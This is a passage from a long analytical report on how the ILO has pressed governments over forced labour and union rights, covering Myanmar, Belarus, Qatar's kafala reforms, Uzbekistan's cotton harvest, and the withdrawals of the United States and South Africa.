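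By IndustriALL's figures, the garment workers earn less than $540 million a year in total, about an eighth of the sector's exports in 2024. Much of the rest pays for imported cloth, so the export total overstates what the military would lose if the brands left. Myanmar also sells natural gas, which brings in large sums and employs far fewer people. The case for acting on jet fuel, gas payments and named military companies is therefore stronger than the case for a general trade ban. The *Fulcrum* article also proposes supporting livelihoods in areas outside the military's control and requiring companies to assess what the regime gains from its currency rules as well as from direct business with the army.

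### The three resolutions compared

| | Myanmar, 2000 | Belarus, 2023 | Myanmar, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Failure to act on the 1998 inquiry into forced labour | Failure to act on the 2004 inquiry into union rights, then the dissolution of all independent unions | Failure to act on the 2023 inquiry into union rights and forced labour after the coup |
| Time since the inquiry's report | About two years | Almost 19 years | Under two years |
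| Main requests to members | Review relations; international bodies to end activities that support forced labour | Review relations; protect exiles from forced return | Review relations; act on jet fuel, military supplies and funds; protect people from forced return |
| Known effects | ILO officer, complaints mechanism and, in 2012, new laws; forced labour fell in places but continued | No reform; some leaders freed, mainly through a US deal | No reform; at least 12 unionists and labour rights defenders freed; few reported measures by members |

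The gap of almost 19 years before the Conference acted on Belarus probably reduced the ILO's influence there. By then, the independent unions that could have used the resolution at home had been dissolved, or their leaders were in prison or exile. Delay doesn't explain the outcome in Myanmar, where the Conference moved about as fast in 2025 as it had in 2000.

Trade offers a better explanation. It gave the ILO's judgment much of its weight in the first Myanmar case, but Myanmar's current military rulers have kept the country's EU trade preferences without meeting the ILO's demands, and Belarus, which lost its preferences in 2007, relies on Russia. It is still early to compare the cases, because the legal changes that followed the 2000 resolution took almost 12 years.

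## What did Qatar's reforms owe to the complaint and to technical cooperation?

Unlike Belarus and Myanmar, which rejected the recommendations of their Commissions of Inquiry, Qatar made a deal before the Governing Body appointed one. In late 2017 it agreed to reform its labour laws with ILO help, paid for by Qatar, and the Governing Body closed the complaint. The main reforms followed over the next four years, while Qatar was preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup.

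### Kafala and the 2014 complaint

Migrants make up over 91 per cent of Qatar's population (Human Rights Watch, *World Report 2026: Qatar*, 2026). Like most Gulf states, Qatar has regulated them through kafala, or sponsorship, which ties a migrant's legal residence and job to one sponsor, usually the employer. Under a 2009 law, workers needed their employer's permission to change jobs or leave the country (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, *The Kafala System and Migrant Workers’ Rights in the Gulf Countries*, 2026). An employer could therefore stop paying wages and still keep the worker. Many workers had also gone into debt to pay recruiters, and many employers kept their workers' passports. Convention 29 defines forced labour as work that someone does under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily. A worker who came willingly but can't resign or go home may fit that definition.

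FIFA awarded Qatar the 2022 World Cup in December 2010. Unions first tried the ILO's lighter procedures, with a representation about forced labour and a case before the Committee on Freedom of Association. Both led to calls for Qatar to change its laws, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2 ILO rulings*. On 12 June 2014, 12 worker delegates filed an Article 26 complaint under Convention 29, on forced labour, and Convention 81, on labour inspection. The ILO's *Complaint against Qatar, 326th Governing Body Session (March 2016)* (2016) lists signatories from Kenya and Pakistan, whose citizens work in Qatar, and from four Arab countries. The complaint could not cover union rights because Qatar had not ratified the conventions that protect them, 87 and 98.

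### Three years of deadlines

The Governing Body kept open the possibility of a Commission and set dates for considering it. The Governing Body's chair, a Japanese ambassador, led a tripartite visit to Qatar from 1 to 5 March 2016, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Geneva's *ILO high-level tripartite visit to Qatar* (2016). Luc Cortebeeck, who led the workers' side, had signed the complaint. The visitors saw housing with 10 to 12 workers in each small room, according to Gulf News' *UN gives Qatar a year to end forced labour*. They still advised giving Qatar a year to show whether a new sponsorship law worked in practice (Nebehay, *ILO to give Qatar a year to solve labour issues*, 2016).

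That law, No. 21 of 2015, took effect in December 2016, and the government claimed it had abolished sponsorship. Amnesty International, in *Qatar*, urged the Governing Body to keep the complaint open. Its caution was justified, because most workers still needed their employer's consent to leave the country until 2018 and to change jobs until 2020.

In November 2016 the Governing Body asked Qatar to accept ILO help with ending sponsorship, improving inspection and safety, and "giving a voice to workers", according to the ILO's *Complaint against Qatar, 329th Governing Body Session (March 2017)* (2017). In March 2017 it moved the deadline to November. The United Arab Emirates and Sudan lobbied unsuccessfully for the ILO to drop the complaint, according to *ILO defers consideration of Comission of Inquiry into Qatar* (2017).

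Qatar passed two laws that August, one setting up committees to resolve labour disputes and one protecting domestic workers. In October it agreed a cooperation programme with the ILO. Sharan Burrow, the general secretary of the ITUC, then said she would recommend withdrawing the complaint, and the ITUC stopped asking FIFA to move the World Cup, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Qatar announces significant labour reforms for migrant workers*. The unions gave up two forms of pressure in return for promises that Qatar had yet to keep. On 8 November the Governing Body closed the complaint unanimously after a 45-minute meeting, as Nebehay reported in *ILO closes workers' complaint against World Cup host Qatar* (2017).

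### The programme and the reforms

Qatar contributed $25 million to the ILO as part of the package, according to the New York Times investigation *In World Cup Run-Up, Qatar Pressed U.N. Agency Not to Investigate Abuses* (Ruiz and Huertes, 2023). The ILO opened a project office in Doha on 30 April 2018. Its staff worked with the labour ministry on wages, inspection and safety, recruitment, forced labour and workers' representation, and reported to the Governing Body each November from 2018 to 2020. A second phase, from July 2021 to December 2023, did not require formal reports to the Governing Body, but the ILO kept publishing progress reports. In March 2024 the two sides extended the programme for four more years, according to *Labour reform*, by Qatar's Government Communications Office.

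Most of the figures below come from *Labour reforms in Qatar* (2022), a note that staff of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) wrote with the ILO's Doha office.

| Reform | Date | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Wage protection system: employers must pay through Qatari banks within seven days of the due date | 2015 | 96% of eligible workers registered in 2020, up from 58% in 2019 |
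| Exit permits: most workers may leave Qatar without the employer's permission | 2018; domestic workers added later | No figure |
| Fund to cover unpaid wages | Set up in 2018 | $160 million to about 37,000 workers by August 2022 |
| Job changes without the employer's consent | Law of August 2020 | Over 240,000 in the first year, about a tenth of the workforce |
| Minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, plus food and housing or allowances for them | In force March 2021 | Higher basic pay for about 280,000 workers, 13% of the private-sector workforce |
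| Heat rules: no outdoor work from 10 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. between 1 June and 15 September, or at any time above a set heat level | May 2021 | Over 338 companies shut down for breaches in summer 2021 |

The heat level is 32.1°C on an index that combines temperature, humidity, wind and sun. Workers can also stop work if they think heat endangers their health.

These numbers show that many people used the new rights, and a quarter of a million job changes would be unlikely if the reform existed only on paper. But they don't include workers who tried to leave an employer and failed. Payments from the wage fund average about $4,300, nearly nine months' pay for someone on the minimum wage with allowances. So either workers waited a long time for help or many of them earned more than the minimum.

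### What workers and human rights groups found

The government had set up the wage fund for workers whose employers failed to pay, but in its first years it did little for some of them. Human Rights Watch found in *Qatar* (2020) that at least 400 employees of one large contractor had gone unpaid for over ten months without getting money from the fund.

Another worker interviewed by Human Rights Watch, a plumber called Henry, worked up to 14 hours a day at a hotel in Lusail. His employer withheld one month's salary as a "security deposit" and, for two months, paid him 30 per cent less than his basic wages.

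The ILO and its critics agree on much of this. The note written with the Doha office calls non-payment of wages the workers' main concern. It also describes employers cancelling the identity cards of workers who tried to change jobs, or reporting them for the offence of "absconding". According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, Amnesty International found that workers still hesitated to move for fear of such retaliation. Amnesty also interviewed 34 security guards at eight companies shortly before the World Cup and found excessive hours, compulsory overtime and weeks without a rest day. These abuses happened after the main reforms had taken effect.

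Workers had little protection if they complained together. Migrants could not join unions. In August 2022 the authorities arrested at least 60 foreign workers after a demonstration over months of unpaid wages, and deported some of them.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *After the final whistle* draws on interviews with 78 workers from six countries, all of whom reported exploitation during the tournament. Partner organisations helped with the interviews, and workers with grievances were probably more likely to take part, so the interviews can establish that abuses happened but not how common they were. One worker said that a visiting human rights delegate asked the boss of the workers' camp about problems and was told there were none, which suggests why official inspections might have missed them.

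The number of deaths is uncertain because the authorities did not investigate many of them. In a November 2021 report, the ILO counted 50 work-related deaths and 506 severe injuries in 2020. It also called for more investigation of deaths that might be work-related but that the official categories left out. Amnesty International had found that death certificates for migrants, many of them young and apparently healthy, gave causes such as "cardiac arrest" without adequate investigation. If heat killed some of these people, the figure of 50 is too low by an unknown amount.

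### What has lasted since the World Cup

The legal reforms have survived, but enforcement problems have continued. *Qatar's Biggest Cheerleader Is Finally Challenging It on Workers' Rights* (Smythe, 2023) reports that in March 2023 the ITUC expressed "deep concern" that the tournament would leave no lasting benefit. This criticism is more telling because the ITUC had earlier praised Qatar. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Qatar* (2023) described "escalating wage theft" among workers who had stayed.

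In October 2023 the ILO told a Geneva news outlet that labour courts ruled for workers in more than 80 per cent of cases, though a hearing could take several months to arrange (ILO, 2023). The wait matters because workers must in effect stay in Qatar to argue their cases, and often settle for far less than they are owed, as Amnesty International pointed out that November. In 2021, 75 per cent of complaints ended in settlements, but that figure does not separate workers who recovered everything from those who gave up most of their claims to go home.

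Some of the failures start with the state. In December 2025 Human Rights Watch reported that government bodies and other large clients were paying contractors late, which left workers at the bottom of the chain unpaid. Some payments due within 45 days took up to a year, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch raises concern over unpaid labor in Qatar* (2025). A wage protection system can detect that a subcontractor has not paid its staff, but fining the subcontractor does little to get them paid if a ministry owes it the money.

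Human Rights Watch also found that in 2025 workers who wanted to change jobs still needed, in practice, a signed letter from their employer approving their resignation, and that the government had not raised the minimum wage since 2021. Human Rights Watch considers the heat limit too high to protect workers. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Qatar 2025* adds that the labour law still excludes domestic workers, who are covered by a separate, weaker law. Neither Qatar nor FIFA had ensured compensation for the abuses linked to the tournament.

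Reform resumed in 2026. In June the emir issued Law No. 9, amending the labour law, which the ministry presented as a way to make the labour market more efficient and attract investment, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar introduces major labor law reforms to boost market efficiency* (2026). The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) welcomed a requirement for larger workplaces to have joint committees, made up of equal numbers of managers and elected workers. In 2022 only 40 companies, with about 30,000 employees, had them. A six-year strategy published on 1 December 2026 is meant to extend workplace representation to nearly 900,000 workers, as Adly (2026) reports in *Qatar charts new course with 6-year labour strategy*. Workers can take a complaint to a committee, but they can't legally strike if the managers ignore it.

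### Complaint, tournament, government and ILO

The complaint had its clearest effect before November 2017. Qatar passed the two August laws and agreed to the cooperation programme within three months of the Governing Body's deadline. But the changes that mattered most to workers, on exit permits and changing jobs, came after the complaint closed. The threat of a Commission secured the promises, but something else must have helped make the government carry them out.

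The World Cup is the most likely explanation for Qatar's reforms. May Romanos, an Amnesty researcher, told the journalist Grant Wahl that there had been no progress in the first eight or nine years, and that Qatar agreed to reform because of the attention the tournament brought (Wahl, *The Qatar Chronicles, Part I*). But publicity alone had achieved little between 2010 and 2014, and the complaint turned it into specific demands with deadlines. The tournament also gave the complaint more force. Venezuela could ignore a Commission's findings, but Qatar was about to host the world's press and had more to lose from an official inquiry into forced labour. Qatar had another reason to want foreign support after Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with it in June 2017.

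The government credits its own plans, maintaining in its *Statement of the Government Communications Office regarding the ILO's Decision* that it had recognised the need for better conditions in its 2030 development vision well before work began on the World Cup sites. Other Gulf states also had development plans, yet Qatar was the first to dismantle the worst parts of kafala, so a plan was probably not enough. The 2026 law is better evidence of the government's own interest in reform, since Qatar adopted it more than three years after the World Cup, with no complaint pending. The ILO argues that employers can gain too, because they save money by hiring workers already in Qatar instead of recruiting abroad.

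The ILO's technical work had the most influence on what the reforms contained. Research on heat stress, which the ILO calls the largest ever done, informed the 2021 heat rules. The two 2020 amendments on changing jobs also came out of the cooperation programme, according to *Tackling Forced Labor in Qatar*, a legal commentary. The ILO's Doha office helped with cases involving over 11,000 workers. A Commission of Inquiry would not have stayed in the country to do this. But the office could only advise inspectors and courts, and the reforms have fallen short in enforcement.

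### Can a country pay for its own review?

The main objection to the arrangement is that Qatar paid for the office that publicly assessed its progress. The office needed Qatar's agreement to continue after each phase, which gave its staff a reason to avoid offending the ministry. Ruiz and Huertes reported that Qatar had lobbied hard against an inquiry, and that just before the World Cup its labour ministry asked the ILO not to say anything that could overshadow the tournament. Labour advocates told them that the ILO's public statements had been one-sided. *Qatar sets outstanding benchmark in labour reforms* (Bolorunduro, 2025) reported that the ILO's director in Qatar was still calling the country a model for the region in November 2025. A month later, Human Rights Watch reported on unpaid contractors.

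The ILO rejected the New York Times account and, according to Doha News, replied that it ran more than 40 similar programmes in 24 other countries. That shows the funding was ordinary, but ordinary funding can still influence what an office publishes. The ILO's record is a better defence, because in its reports it included the injury figures, criticised the gaps in the data on deaths, and in 2023 acknowledged "significant challenges". Labour officials also told the two reporters that public criticism would have undermined delicate negotiations, and the reporters found that workers' rights had improved.

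The Committee of Experts, which Qatar does not pay for, continued to review Qatar's compliance with Conventions 29 and 81. The risk is that outsiders treat the Doha project office's reports as a substitute for that review. Something close to this happened in 2022, when European parliamentarians received a briefing that the office had helped to write.

Qatar's money would have mattered less if the Governing Body had kept the complaint open until the reforms were working, as it has done with Bangladesh. Qatar might have refused to sign on those terms. But with the complaint still open, the unions could have raised the question of a Commission of Inquiry again, for example in 2020, when hundreds of workers were waiting for wages. Even after the closure, worker delegates could have filed a new complaint, though the first had taken more than three years to reach a settlement. The Qatari model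 has spread nonetheless. Kunti reported in *Qatar bis repetita* in November 2026 that unions had agreed to drop their complaints against Saudi Arabia, the host of the 2034 World Cup, in return for a five-year reform framework that includes joint inspections.

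## Who ended state-organised forced labour in Uzbekistan's cotton harvest?

Uzbek officials used to order children, teachers, doctors and many others to pick cotton by hand every autumn. Younger pupils mostly stopped going to the fields in about 2012. Forced picking by adults fell sharply from 2018 and had nearly ended by 2021. Unlike Qatar, which changed its laws with a complaint pending and a World Cup ahead, Uzbekistan made these changes without facing a Commission of Inquiry or preparing to host a tournament. The ILO, the clothing brands that boycotted Uzbek cotton, the World Bank and President Shavkat Mirziyoyev can all claim some credit, and the dates of the changes offer a way to test those claims.

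### How officials filled the fields

The forced labour system came from Soviet central planning. Each year the state set a production plan for cotton and divided it among regions, districts and farms. Farmers who took state loans for seed and fuel had to deliver a set tonnage, at prices that left little for wages. Regional and district governors, called hokims, answered to the central government for meeting the plan. When too few people volunteered, the hokims told schools, hospitals, banks and factories how many pickers to supply. Neighbourhood committees, called mahallas, recruited the unemployed. Anyone with money could pay someone else to pick in their place.

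A 2007 survey of six rural districts, reported in *Forced Child Labour in Uzbekistan*, found widespread compulsory recruitment of schoolchildren for up to two months. As late as September 2019, the hokim (governor) of Syrdarya district issued a written order giving state institutions and private companies quotas of pickers to supply, according to the ILO's *Third-party monitoring of child labour and forced labour* (2020).

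Uzbekistan had ratified Convention 29 on forced labour and, in 1997, Convention 105, which forbids governments to use forced labour for economic development. But senior officials had reason to keep the forced labour system. Cotton income went into a fund whose finances only they could see, according to the International Labor Rights Forum, an American campaign group.

### Denials, a boycott and the first monitors

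Employers helped take the case to the ILO. In October 2008 the International Organisation of Employers sent the Committee of Experts information about violations of both forced labour conventions. It wrote again in 2009, and the government replied in January 2010. The Committee discussed the exchange in an observation on Convention 182, which covers the worst forms of child labour. The child rights network CRIN reproduces the observation in *UZBEKISTAN*.

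Employers and unions usually want the Conference Committee to hear different cases, but they agreed on Uzbekistan's. At the June 2011 hearing, Uzbekistan's government denied using forced child labour and offered to have a union it controlled monitor the harvest, according to Anti-Slavery International's *Calls to investigate forced child labour in Uzbekistan*. The government had not invited an ILO mission.

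Meanwhile the Cotton Campaign, an alliance of human rights groups, unions, investors and business associations, was asking brands to stop using Uzbek cotton. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uzbekistan*, 331 brands and retailers joined the boycott after 2009. In December 2011 the European Parliament refused to approve a textile trade agreement with Uzbekistan because of forced child labour.

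In 2012 Mirziyoyev, then prime minister, banned schoolchildren from the harvest. Most younger pupils stayed in class that autumn, but officials still sent older ones to the fields and called up more adults to replace the children.

In June 2013 the government told the Conference Committee that no children had picked cotton the year before. The Cotton Campaign's *International Workers, Employers, Governments Call on Uzbekistan to End Forced Labour* records the employers' reply that, if so, the government had no reason to refuse independent monitors. The committee asked Uzbekistan to accept an ILO mission for that autumn's harvest, and this time it did.

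The mission could look only at child labour, and its teams included government representatives. The US Department of Labor's *Uzbekistan* reports that the mission found 53 children aged 16 or 17 in the fields, and concludes that the government had kept most primary pupils out but was still sending older children. Because officials were present during the visits, 53 can't be read as an estimate of how many children were picking. The Cotton Campaign objected that the ILO had not reported systematic forced child labour despite evidence collected by the campaign's members. During the same harvest, the authorities arrested independent monitors, and campaigners attributed eleven deaths to the forced labour system.

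### How the ILO counted forced pickers

The World Bank was lending Uzbekistan money for farming, irrigation and education, and activists complained that it was supporting forced labour. Its loan agreements came to let it suspend payments if credible evidence of forced or child labour emerged in the project areas. The Bank then engaged the ILO to monitor the harvest from 2015. The European Union, the United States, Switzerland and Germany's development agency contributed to the fund that supported this work, so Uzbekistan was not paying for its own monitoring, unlike Qatar, which paid for the ILO's work in Doha.

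In a statement carried by Human Rights Watch's *Uzbekistan* (2017), the Cotton Campaign argued that the government's involvement in monitoring had weakened the ILO's findings on the 2016 harvest. By 2019, according to the ILO, no state representatives took part in the monitoring. Each field team had an ILO monitor, an independently recruited interpreter and an Uzbek human rights activist. One of the activists was Elena Urlaeva, whom police had repeatedly detained for documenting the harvest.

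The teams received random map coordinates on the morning of each visit and drove unannounced to the nearest field where people were picking. They handed out information to everyone there, stayed for up to four hours, and interviewed up to two pickers and a farmer or brigade leader. Pickers who didn't want others to see them talking could arrange an interview elsewhere.

The national estimates relied on a telephone survey of 6,000 people aged 18 to 50, of whom 722 had picked cotton that year. Interviewers asked about forced labour indirectly, using the item count technique, which hides individual answers. One randomly chosen group heard four ordinary statements and said only how many were true of them. The other group heard the same four plus one about forced labour. If the first group averages 1.50 and the second 1.56, then about 6 per cent of the second group counted the extra statement.

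| Harvest | Forced pickers | Share of all pickers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 448,000 | 14% |
| 2017 | 364,000 | 13% |
| 2018 | 170,000 | 6.8% |
| 2019 | 102,000 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | roughly 70,000 | about 4% |
| 2021 | (no total given) | about 1% |

Modern Diplomacy's *Systemic forced labour and child labour has come to an end* (2021) reports that the 2020 figures are based on more than 9,000 interviews. The Uzbek news site Kun.uz reports that the 2021 figures are based on 11,000.

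The ILO understates the uncertainty in these estimates. Its margin of error for the 722 pickers in 2019, 4.4 percentage points, comes from a formula for a plain yes-or-no question, but comparing the averages of two half-samples is much noisier. If people's counts typically differ from their group's average by about one statement, the margin is nearly 15 points, more than twice the estimate. The fall from 6.8 to 5.9 per cent therefore means little. About two-thirds of the 40 per cent fall in forced pickers that year came from the workforce shrinking from 2.4 million to 1.75 million. The longer decline is harder to attribute to chance, because a noisy method should also have produced some increases.

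### Were people too afraid to tell the truth?

Critics doubted that people would speak freely to a stranger on the phone in a country where officials could have them fired, and wanted confidential testimony and investigative work instead of phone polls. An evaluation by the Corruption and Human Rights Initiative found factual errors and serious methodological flaws in the ILO's report on the 2017 harvest. The ILO called its methods "rigorous", according to the trade publication Just Style. The item count technique protects a respondent only if she understands it and trusts the caller. The activists in the fields also wore labour ministry badges, which gave them access but may have made them look official.

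Part of the disagreement was about definitions. The ILO counted people as forced labourers if they faced a threat or believed they did, but not if they agreed to pick because of social pressure. An American clothing industry association objected when the ILO introduced a category of "reluctant workers". A nurse who fears that her head doctor will remember a refusal could be classed as threatened or as socially pressured. The Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *Unfinished work in the fight against forced labor* (2020) stressed such cases. It found that workers in insecure jobs could not refuse, and that others feared the consequences when someone with power over them recruited them.

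Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement between the ILO and the Uzbek Forum, which is run by the exiled activist Umida Niyazova. The ILO found that local officials had systematically followed the 2019 ban on recruiting students, teachers and medical staff, but the Forum documented health and education workers sent to pick cotton early that season in Karakalpakstan, in the west of the country. Both found members of the armed forces in the fields.

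The best evidence that fear did not produce the fall in the ILO's estimates came in March 2022, when the Uzbek Forum reported no forced labour imposed by the central government in the 2021 harvest. The Forum had spent years documenting abuses that the government denied, and it did not depend on the ILO's phone survey. If fear had produced the fall, the Forum's monitors should still have found mass mobilisation.

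### What changed in law, and when the boycott ended

President Islam Karimov died in September 2016, and Mirziyoyev succeeded him. In September 2017 Mirziyoyev raised forced labour in a speech to the UN General Assembly. Within days the government recalled students, teachers and medical staff from the fields mid-harvest. It later stopped employers from using a labour code article on temporary transfers to send staff to pick cotton.

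Before the 2019 harvest, the government raised fines for forced labour tenfold and doubled the number of labour inspectors to 400. It punished 259 officials and managers that season, including the hokim (governor) of Bagat district. From January 2020 a repeat offence was a crime, though a first offence still brought only an administrative fine. A decree that year announced the end of state cotton quotas.

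The ILO concluded that systematic forced labour had not occurred in 2019, and after the 2020 harvest it encouraged international companies to buy Uzbek cotton. The boycott continued for another year, until the Cotton Campaign ended it on 10 March 2022, the day the Uzbek Forum published its findings on the 2021 harvest (Cotton Campaign, 2022). Campaigners evidently trusted the independent monitors more than the ILO, whose judgment alone did not reopen the market.

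### The harvests of 2023 to 2026

The ILO stopped its national monitoring after the 2021 harvest, so most of the later evidence comes from the Uzbek Forum and its partners. The Forum and Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 75 farmers between October 2023 and December 2025 and found that the government had ended state-imposed forced labour of pickers but still used coercion to control cotton and wheat farmers. According to The Diplomat's *Pickers and Clusters* (2025), the 2024 harvest was short of pickers and the government went back on some of its better legislation.

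The decree against quotas had changed little for farmers, whose contracts still set a fixed volume of cotton. In the 2025 season, officials expected each farmer to pick about 4 per cent of that volume every day, according to *Will Uzbekistan Finally Solve the Problem of Forced Labor Through Mechanization?* (2026), by the Uzbek Forum for Human Rights. Some officials again coerced people into picking. In October, 32 employees of a library centre in Bukhara region went to pick cotton and signed a statement that they had volunteered, but the labour inspectorate penalised the centre's director for coercion. Bank staff received verbal orders to pick at weekends or pay a substitute. The Forum called such cases isolated, and blamed them on a system that punishes hokims (local governors) both for missing the quota and for forcing people to meet it.

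In September 2026 Mirziyoyev said that past policies had made Uzbeks "slaves to cotton" (Pannier, *Uzbekistan Cotton*, 2026). Two months later the government announced a record harvest and a higher yield target for 2027 (Euronews, *Uzbekistan sets higher 2027 cotton yield target after record harvest*, 2026). Coercion also persists elsewhere in farming. In November the Uzbek Forum for Human Rights' *State-Imposed Forced Labor and Exploitation in Uzbekistan’s Silk Sector* (2026) described farmers' forced labour in silk production. That month the Forum also reported that a farmer in Navoi region had taken his own life in a sobering-up facility, where an officer had brought him after he refused to move his farm equipment.

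Workers have few organisations of their own to resist such orders. Uzbekistan ratified Convention 87 in December 2016, but the authorities refused to register Chiroq, a labour rights group, and the main union federation has long been close to the state. Employees of the cotton company Indorama Agro formed an independent union in 2021 and soon complained of pressure to leave it. The American Solidarity Center signed an agreement with the labour ministry in December 2022 to help workers protect their rights, but in February 2026 the Cotton Campaign was still calling on the government to let farmers organise freely.

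### What the timing suggests

If one of the four pressures was decisive, change should have followed it, for children first and then for adults.

| Explanation | When change should have come | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO review | After the 2011 and 2013 hearings, and once monitors arrived | Good fit | Poor fit: the share forced hardly moved from 2015 to 2017 |
| Boycott | Gradually, as brands joined from 2009 | Fits, but so does European trade pressure | Fits only from 2017 |
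| World Bank conditions | From 2015, first in the project areas | Too late | Poor fit: two years of monitoring with little change |
| Presidential decision | Soon after September 2016 | Too late | Good fit |

ILO review has the strongest claim to having ended forced labour by children, though not the only one. The 2012 ban came a year after the first of those hearings, but also months after the European Parliament's vote, so the dates can't separate their effects. The government's later conduct suggests that outside scrutiny of some kind mattered. Campaigners and the first ILO mission concentrated on children, and officials replaced child pickers with adults, who drew less foreign attention, to meet the tonnage still expected of each district.

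The change of president best explains when forced labour ended for adults. Mirziyoyev had supervised the harvest for years as prime minister, so he knew how it worked, and he was not an obvious reformer. His reasons were probably economic. By the ILO's figures, cotton fell from 90 per cent of exports in 1992 to 3.4 per cent in 2016, which made the old system less valuable to the state. The boycott had done little harm to Karimov's government while buyers in China and Bangladesh kept taking raw cotton, but it was a bigger obstacle for Mirziyoyev, who wanted Uzbek factories to sell clothes to Western brands. On this reading, the boycott supplied much of the motive for ending forced labour, and the new president's plans made the boycott effective.

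World Bank conditions look weakest as a cause. The Bank never suspended a loan over forced labour in the harvest, and the risk of suspension did not noticeably change the harvests of 2015 and 2016. But the loans brought ILO monitors into the country every year, and from 2017 the government could use their findings to identify offending officials and persuade foreign buyers that the change was real. Without the monitors, the president could still have recalled the teachers from the fields, but he would have had more trouble convincing brands that the teachers had stayed in their schools.

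The reform depended so much on a decision at the top that it could weaken if the president's priorities change, most likely through the surviving quotas. The same hokims will be responsible for meeting the higher target for 2027. The EU-funded GSP Hub's *GSP convention compliance database on Uzbekistan* lists the Committee of Experts' last comment on Convention 105 in Uzbekistan as made in 2024 and the next regular report as due in 2026. Because the ILO has suspended most regular reports for that year, the government will probably not have to account for its harvests until it writes its forced labour report in 2027.

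## What happens when a member leaves the ILO or threatens to?

The ILO cannot stop a member from leaving, so any government under review can threaten to leave. South Africa left in 1966 and the United States in 1977, and both came back. Nicaragua's government also decided to leave. Uzbekistan's government stayed through years of criticism and eventually let ILO monitors in.

### The terms of leaving

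Under Article 1 of the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), a state that wants to leave must pay its debts and give two years' notice, counted from the day the Director-General receives it. During those two years, the state still owes dues and reports and can still send delegates. The delay also leaves time to bargain, and Poland used it in the 1980s to reverse its decision to leave.

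A state that leaves the ILO remains bound by the conventions it has ratified "for the period provided for in the Convention". For most conventions, this means until the state withdraws from the convention itself during a window that typically opens for a year once every ten years. It is less clear who would monitor a former member's compliance. Article 1 of the ILO Constitution preserves all obligations "relating" to a ratified convention, which ought to include reporting, but the articles on reports and complaints refer only to members. A former member also has no delegation for the Conference Committee to question.

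A government that leaves the ILO in anger loses little permanently, because rejoining is easy. A UN member state rejoins by writing to the Director-General that it accepts the ILO Constitution, and the other members don't vote on its return. Germany, Italy and Japan all left around the time of the Second World War and later came back.

The ILO would struggle to enforce the condition about debts. The World Health Organization had a similar condition, but the United States left without paying what it owed, as CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports. The ILO could refuse to recognise such an exit, but it can't make a government attend meetings or send money.

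### The United States leaves, 1975–1980

Congress agreed to ILO membership in 1934 on the understanding that the organisation's proposals would be no more than recommendations to the United States. In 1970 it held back American dues after the ILO appointed a Soviet official as an assistant director-general. In June 1975 the Conference gave observer status to the Palestine Liberation Organization, and that November Secretary of State Henry Kissinger sent notice of withdrawal. Schaefer and Pletka (2021), in *International Labor Organization*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, list the four complaints in his letter:

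- governments controlled a growing number of the worker and employer delegates
- the ILO was selective about whose human rights abuses it pursued
- the Conference had condemned Israel without first holding an inquiry
- the ILO was spending too much time on political questions outside its remit

The first two complaints were aimed mainly at the Soviet bloc, where the Communist Party ran both the unions and the factories. Kissinger had good evidence for the second. In 1974 the Conference Committee criticised the Soviet Union over forced labour, and so many delegates abstained that the vote to adopt its report was void. The same thing happened in 1977. That year's Conference also failed to adopt reforms that the United States had proposed, and President Jimmy Carter let the withdrawal take effect in November.

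The ILO lost about a quarter of its budget. It cut its programme by roughly a fifth and eliminated more than 200 posts. Some other governments made extra payments to cover part of the gap.

Carter brought the United States back into the ILO in February 1980. He said that members had strengthened the independence of worker and employer delegates, investigated human rights complaints against countries including the Soviet Union, and made the organisation less political. The exit probably helped, because the remaining members wanted American funding back and knew from Kissinger's letter what would satisfy Washington. But Western governments and unions inside the ILO had to win the votes, and they might have won some of them with the Americans present. Carter also had reason to describe the changes generously, since he was reversing his own decision. Still, three years later the ILO opened an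 inquiry into Poland, the kind of case Kissinger had accused it of avoiding.

### Why so few ratifications?

When the United States left, it had ratified only seven conventions, nearly all about seafarers, so its departure cost the ILO money but barely reduced the Committee of Experts' workload. It has now ratified 14, of which ten are in force, according to *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO* (Schaefer, 2026). Only two are fundamental conventions, one on forced labour and one on the worst forms of child labour. By 2021, 146 countries had ratified all eight conventions then classed as fundamental.

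Most of this results from a working rule among American officials, employers and unions that the government sends no ILO convention to the Senate if ratifying it would require changing federal or state law. When the Senate approved a convention on consulting employers and unions in 1988, it added that the United States did not intend to use ratification to change state law. The United States ratifies only where it believes its laws already comply, although the ILO expects ratifying states to change laws that fall short.

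Schaefer and Pletka defend the practice, noting that Cuba, Venezuela and Zimbabwe have ratified all eight conventions and ignore them. American workers can also rely on courts and inspectors that Cuban workers lack. But the rule keeps the experts from reviewing the areas where American law and ILO standards differ, such as the right to strike. The Committee on Freedom of Association can hear complaints about the right to strike, but New York kept its ban on public-sector strikes after the committee found against it.

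### South Africa outside the ILO, 1966–1994

The ILO wanted to keep the United States as a member, but many of its members wanted South Africa to leave. In 1961 the Conference condemned apartheid and asked the Governing Body to advise South Africa to withdraw until it abandoned the policy. In 1963 African delegates and their allies walked out when a South African delegate began to speak, and the Governing Body then excluded South Africa from the meetings it controlled.

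The Constitution gave the ILO no power to expel or suspend a member over its racial policy. Delegates drafted amendments in 1964 to create that power, but too few states ever ratified them. South Africa had already given notice of withdrawal that March, and it left two years later.

South Africa had ratified none of the main conventions on forced labour, union rights or discrimination, so the duties that survived its exit had almost nothing to do with apartheid. The ILO instead opposed apartheid from outside. The Conference adopted a declaration against it in July 1964, and the Director-General reported on it every year until it was being dismantled. The reports covered subjects such as jobs reserved by law for white workers, the pass laws that controlled where Black people could live and work, and the legal obstacles to Black unions. From 1981 the Conference also asked governments, employers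 and unions to report what they were doing to put pressure on South Africa. The ILO also trained and supported Black trade unionists.

South Africa gave Black unions legal recognition in 1979, while it was outside the ILO. The mass strikes in Durban in 1973, the Soweto uprising of 1976 and employers' desire for someone to negotiate with explain this better than the ILO's reports do. Foreign unions and campaigners could use the reports to press companies with South African factories, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the wider anti-apartheid movement.

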